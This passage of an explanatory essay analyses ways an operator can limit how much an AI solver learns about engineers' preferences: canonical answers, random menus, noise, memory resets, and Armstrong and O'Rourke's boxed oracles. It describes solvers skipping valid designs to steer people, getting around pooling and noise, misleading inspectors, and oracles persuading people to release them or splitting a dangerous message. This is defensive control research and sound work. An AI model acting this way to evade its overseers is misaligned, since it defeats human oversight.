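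The researchers labelled a video "explore" when they found no link to the user's earlier behaviour, so videos with that label weren't necessarily experiments. A video that TikTok showed to everyone could get the same label as one it chose to test a new interest. Adaptive questions could also be labelled "exploit", because they depend on earlier behaviour.

A solver's written reasoning might help an auditor tell these explanations apart, but it may leave out what influenced the menu. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an answer as influenced by information about a user's preferences if the answer would plausibly have been different without it. The models' reasoning reflected this influence more or less faithfully depending on where and how they received the information. So an auditor should still run the shuffling test even if the reasoning doesn't mention the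 engineer's preferences.

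## Ways to limit the solver's control over menus

Detecting targeted menus requires a declared rule and a lot of data, so a solver's operator may prefer to prevent them. The operator can intervene when the solver produces candidates, when something selects a menu from them, when the engineer's pick goes back to the solver, or when the solver stores what it has learned.

### One permitted answer

The strictest measure is for the operator to write a formal specification and accept only one answer to it, such as the shortest valid proof, or the first bridge in a numbered catalogue that passes a load test. If 1,000 designs meet the specification, a solver that may return any of them has about 10 bits of freedom in what it shows people, while a solver with only one permitted answer has none.

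Computer scientists call such an answer canonical. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies how a checker with little computing power can make sure it gets the canonical answer from a powerful but untrusted solver. One load test is enough to check that a bridge design passes, but checking that it is the first to pass may require testing every earlier design, and a dishonest solver could skip some valid designs to steer people toward a later one.

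Goldwasser and colleagues have the checker ask questions that a dishonest solver would probably answer wrongly. This works for matching up the points of two networks so that all the links coincide. There may be many such matchings, but the solver can prove that it has returned the canonical one, defined here as the first in alphabetical order. For NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and layout tasks, they show that a fixed number of rounds of questions is very unlikely to be enough, whatever rule defines the canonical answer. A longer exchange can work, but the solver then needs much more computing power. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods for some easier problems, where checking that an answer is canonical takes much less computation than finding it.

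An operator without such a proof can spot-check the solver's work. Suppose the solver returns bridge number 10,001, and the operator tests 100 of the 10,000 earlier bridges at random. If the solver skipped 500 valid bridges, the operator has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If it skipped only one, the chance is 1%.

The engineer can still accept or reject a canonical answer, which reveals up to 1 bit. The specification can reveal much more. An engineer who dislikes the first valid bridge will add a requirement, such as no piers in the river, and the solver learns something from each addition. People also get the first valid answer instead of the best one. This matters little for a proof, since any valid proof establishes the theorem, but it matters a lot for a bridge.

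### Random draws and separate selectors

The operator can let the solver produce many candidates and have something else choose which ones go on the menu. The simplest method is to choose at random, which stops the solver from pairing two designs to test a particular preference.

But a solver that fills the pool still shapes the menu. Suppose it submits ten otherwise identical designs, five that are cheap to build and five that are cheap to maintain. A random pair contains one of each 56% of the time, so that comparison takes less than two menus on average to appear. To prevent this, the operator could combine candidates from several independent solvers. Fixing the pool before the engineer picks anything would stop the solver from adapting it to the engineer's choices, but the solver could still design the initial pool to be informative.

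Random draws also make poor menus. If 20 candidates out of 1,000 are good, a random menu of four includes at least one of them only 8% of the time.

A separate selector can do better by ranking the candidates. *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (Urmian, Liu and Khalil, 2026) analyses recommender systems in which a trained model only scores the items and a program with fixed rules builds the list. The same inputs always produce the same list, so an auditor with a complete log can replay every decision. A visible setting controls exploration by raising the value of items with uncertain scores, and an operator who doesn't want the system to experiment could set it to zero.

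Urmian and colleagues' privacy results are also relevant to adaptive menus. Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a system's output. Apart from a small allowance, changing the record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε is stricter. A solver under such a limit can't react much to any single pick. Urmian and colleagues show that when the scores meet the limit, the finished list does too, provided that everything else the selector uses is public, already protected or counted separately. A candidate pool that the solver wrote in response to the engineer's raw picks doesn't meet this condition.

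The limit also loosens as an engineer makes more picks. With ε = 0.1, one pick can change the probability of a menu by about 11%, but 50 picks by the same engineer could change it by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

The selector needs some information about what people want to build good menus, but it doesn't have to share that information with the solver. For example, the solver might submit a thousand designs, and a selector with a record of the engineer's taste might show the engineer four of them. The solver learns nothing from this unless it finds out which four. The model of what people want is then in the selector instead of the solver. This is an improvement if the selector is a simple program that people can inspect, but less of one if it is another large AI system.

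### The tension in random menus

Random menus prevent the solver from targeting its questions, but their variety makes a record of choices informative. In the example with eight goals, a solver that selects its own menus needs three pairs. If every menu is one of those three pairs, drawn at random, the solver needs 5.5 menus on average to see them all. If only one random menu in 20 is a useful pair, it needs 110 on average. This is much slower, but a solver given a log that repeats a single pair would never learn the person's choices on the other two.

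Random menus also make the log easier to interpret, because nobody has matched them to people's preferences. This helps auditors and researchers, but it helps the solver just as much if the solver gets the log.

The solver learns the least about people's goals, and serves them worst, when it uses a constant menu. Suppose engineers are equally divided among the eight goals, each goal has its own best bridge, and they all have to pick from the same menu.

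| Designs on the constant menu | Engineers who find their best bridge | Most that a pick can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 25% | 1 bit |
| 4 | 50% | 2 bits |
| 8 | 100% | 3 bits |

Giving up targeted questions also means that people must answer more questions to catch the same number of errors. *EgoVeil* (2026) describes a system that makes privacy decisions about video from wearable cameras and can ask the user about some of them. When it asked about the 5% most uncertain decisions, 40% of those would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 16% when it asked about decisions chosen at random. At those rates, catching ten errors would take about 25 targeted questions or 63 random ones.

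The tension eases if the solver never sees the picks. Random menus can then supply data to an auditor without teaching the solver anything.

### Withholding, delaying and pooling picks

If the solver is never told which design the engineer picks, the engineer can choose freely from all eight while the solver gains none of the three bits. But the solver then never gets better at guessing what this engineer wants, so it has to keep sending all eight designs. Sending every design isn't practical when there are a million possible goals.

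Some information can still reach the solver indirectly. If the next task is to add a footpath to the cable-stayed bridge, the solver can infer which design was chosen. An AI agent that picks on a person's behalf can leak information in a similar way. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents and found that the options they click can reveal private information about the user, even when the agents have explicit privacy instructions. It recommends that agents choose a general option over a specific one when both would complete the task.

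If the solver receives picks late, it can't use them to choose its next menu. When searching for an ideal span among eight values, a solver that gets all the picks at the end still finds the answer, but it needs seven pairs instead of three.

Pooling means returning only totals to the solver. If 100 engineers each accept or reject a design, the total has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits instead of 100. This hides what each engineer decided, but not what engineers like in general. Pooling may therefore not protect an independent audit, because a solver that knows which charts reassure most engineers can mislead an inspector it has never dealt with.

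Pooling and delay together may only slow a solver down. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive each round, not which choices earned them. If the learner knows the average delay, its regret increases by an amount that depends on the delay and matters less over a long run. A solver can get around pooling by showing the same option many times in a row, so that nearly all of each total comes from that option.

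Google's *Constraints on Aggregation Reporting data for Attribution Reporting* describes a system that combined several limits. It let advertisers measure what people did after seeing or clicking an ad in Chrome, such as buying the product. Each report carried at most 3 bits after a click and 1 bit after a view. Up to three reports could follow one click, which allowed up to 9 bits. Reports could arrive between an hour and 30 days later. The system added noise to click reports with a default probability of only 0.24%, which removed very little information. Advertisers could attach a 64-bit number to each click, enough to give every click its own label, so these reports were not pooled.

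### Adding noise

The operator can also flip some of the picks before the solver sees them. The engineer still gets the design they chose, and only the solver's copy of the pick is wrong. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard rule for two-option picks, which flips each one with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A 40% chance of flipping corresponds to ε of about 0.41.

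| Picks flipped | Bits left per pick | Fewest picks per bit | Fewest picks per bit if the engineer errs 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 | 96 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 | 385 |

The first two columns of results are for an engineer who makes no mistakes. Even with this engineer, the solver would need at least 104 picks to identify one of eight goals when 40% of the picks are flipped.

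The solver can average out the noise by repeating a question. If it shows the same pair 101 times and the operator independently flips each pick with 40% probability, the majority pick is right 98% of the time. The operator could instead randomly decide once whether to flip the pick for a pair and return the same result whenever that pair comes up again, but the solver might get around this by showing slightly different designs.

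Protecting everything a person reveals is therefore harder than protecting one answer. To keep 100 answers from revealing more than 1 bit in total, the operator has to flip about 44% of them, and for 1,000 answers about 48%. Flipping answers also makes legitimate learning less accurate. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the case where a chatbot's developer protects each user as a whole by flipping answers one at a time. The bound on the error in what the developer learns grows with the square root of the number of answers per user, so it doubles when each user gives four times as many.

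More sophisticated noise wouldn't help much. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) shows that when there are only two possible answers, flipping them at random already achieves the best possible worst-case rate among methods with the same level of protection. It adds that the protection survives any later training that never uses the original answers. If the operator keeps the real picks for its own records and a developer later trains the solver on them, that protection is lost.

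*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) proves that any even minimally useful advertising system must leak some information. Similarly, if an engineer's past picks help the solver propose better bridges for that engineer, the solver must have learned something from those picks.

### Resetting memory between tasks

Erasing the solver's memory after each task stops it from accumulating information across tasks. A solver that shows one pair per bridge gets at most 1 bit before each reset, so it never has all three of the engineer's preferences at once. A solver that shows three pairs per bridge can still find all three, but it has to ask again for each new bridge, so the engineer answers 30 questions over ten bridges instead of three.

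*AgentTell* suggests a compromise in which an agent carries over only the information the next task needs, because clearing everything could prevent tasks that depend on earlier information. But if the solver decides what the next task needs, it can keep any information it chooses.

A reset also has to cover every place where information might be stored. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) points out that personalized AI systems may build explicit or implicit representations of their users, retrieve stored information and pass it through outside tools. Erasing the conversation does not remove this information or undo any training on users' responses. The designs can also carry information. If the engineer attaches last year's bridge design to a new brief, a freshly reset solver can see what the engineer accepted then.

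### Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles

AI safety researchers have considered similar restrictions for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. They propose two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

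The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a fixed list that people believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no. This limits the information that the oracle gives people, whereas an engineer's picks give information to the solver. A solver limited to 32 approved designs can still combine them into 496 different pairs. Each design may be harmless, but the operator hasn't checked what the solver could learn from each pair.

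The oracle can also still learn about people under this design. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people want without being told. To find a promising research project, for example, people could fund both the oracle's suggestion and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this assessment can be entirely subjective. The reward then reveals what the judges value, much as their choice between two options would.

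Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against combining answers. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the combined 10-bit message has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and nobody has established that all of those are safe. There is no problem if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could also spread such a message over several questions if its reward depended on all of them, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle aims only to do well on the current question. By the same arithmetic, ten error-free choices between two options can distinguish 1,024 goals.

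The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Most of the time, the operator shuts it down without a reward and then reads the answer. Occasionally, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system compares it with what actually happens. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such score is −(F − o)². The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

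Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw a prediction earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read that it would earn 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because the network was predicting what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

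A bridge solver with this kind of reward would have no incentive to choose menus to learn from the engineer's picks. It could still learn from the picks if they reached its memory, so the operator should withhold them as well. The main drawback is that the automatic system has to score the hidden designs, and it can use a simulator to score strength but has no way to score beauty. The solver also gets little feedback, since hiding 1% of its answers means one useful score per 100 tasks.

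In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, Armstrong acknowledges that people can't ask them whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms. A reader of Armstrong's *Oracle paper* post objected that a counterfactual oracle could give the same harmful answer every time until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that the oracle would gain nothing by this, because the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, and that designers can define the reward and train the oracle this way. This holds for a system that cares only about its episodic reward, but training might produce a system with longer-term aims.

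### Menus that reveal only what the task needs

The operator could allow only menus that help settle the task, rather than blocking information in general. Suppose an engineer's cost limit is somewhere between 0 and 100 million dollars, and the only available bridge costs 60 million. Offering that bridge settles the task and reveals at most 1 bit about the limit. The earlier halving search would also settle it but reveal about 7 bits.

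*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) studies this idea for auctions and other procedures that ask yes-or-no questions of one person at a time. Haupt and Hitzig call a procedure contextually private if the organiser learns only what is needed to determine the outcome. In an auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, the organiser can start with a high price and lower it until someone accepts. The organiser learns the winning bid and, about the other bidders, only that they would have bid less. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no contextually private procedure exists when the winner pays the second-highest bid, unless the organiser can also ask how many people meet some condition, such as being willing to pay at least $50.

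The operator could block any menu where every possible pick would lead to the same final bridge. This would rule out a pair of options that differ only in how reassuring their charts look. But Kumar's work on minimal experiments showed that for some questions, every menu that answers them also reveals something extra. The operator also has to work out in advance how picks affect the final design, which is difficult when the engineer is still exploring what is possible.

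European law already has a similar rule. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. A record of a named engineer's picks would probably count as personal data. If so, a company would need to explain why it used menus that revealed more about the engineer than it needed to choose a bridge.

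In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) applied the rule to recommender systems for films and music and found that it is hard to define what data is necessary. They looked for the smallest part of each user's history that would keep the recommendations almost as good. One of their methods starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least.

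With a 2% drop in quality allowed, one recommender needed only 49% to 67% of the histories, depending on the dataset, and a simpler one needed 16% to 49%. With no drop allowed, the first recommender needed about 98% or more. So the amount of necessary data depends heavily on the recommender and on a quality threshold that the law doesn't specify. The method also needs the full history to work out which parts are unnecessary, so it can reduce the data a system uses only after that data has been collected. Leaving unnecessary questions out of the menu avoids collecting the data at all.

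The EU is revising the regulation. Its member states agreed on their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and would keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament was still discussing the changes in November. In a study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the European Trade Union Institute warns that the proposal could give employers more grounds to refuse workers' requests for their data. An engineer who wanted to test a solver for information-seeking might need to make such a request to get the log.

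### Retraining, debugging and replacing the solver

None of these rules stops people from changing the solver in response to what it produced. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant called this outer-loop optimisation and considered it weaker than a solver's own search for designs that people will approve. But the information it carries about people's judgement can add up. Suppose a company tests eight versions of its solver every month and keeps the one whose designs engineers accept most often. Each selection carries up to 3 bits of information about the engineers' judgement, so a year of them carries up to 36 bits. This happens even if no version receives a pick, has a memory or controls a menu.

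Debugging also leaks information, because the company fixes only the flaws that inspectors notice. Retraining on accepted designs can leak far more, since each acceptance or rejection in the training data can carry up to 1 bit.

The company can reduce this leak by choosing between versions on the basis of load tests and other measurements that don't depend on anyone's approval. It can also reserve some inspectors for a final audit and keep their verdicts from the developers. But if those inspectors find a serious flaw, the company will want to fix it, and the next version will need new inspectors.
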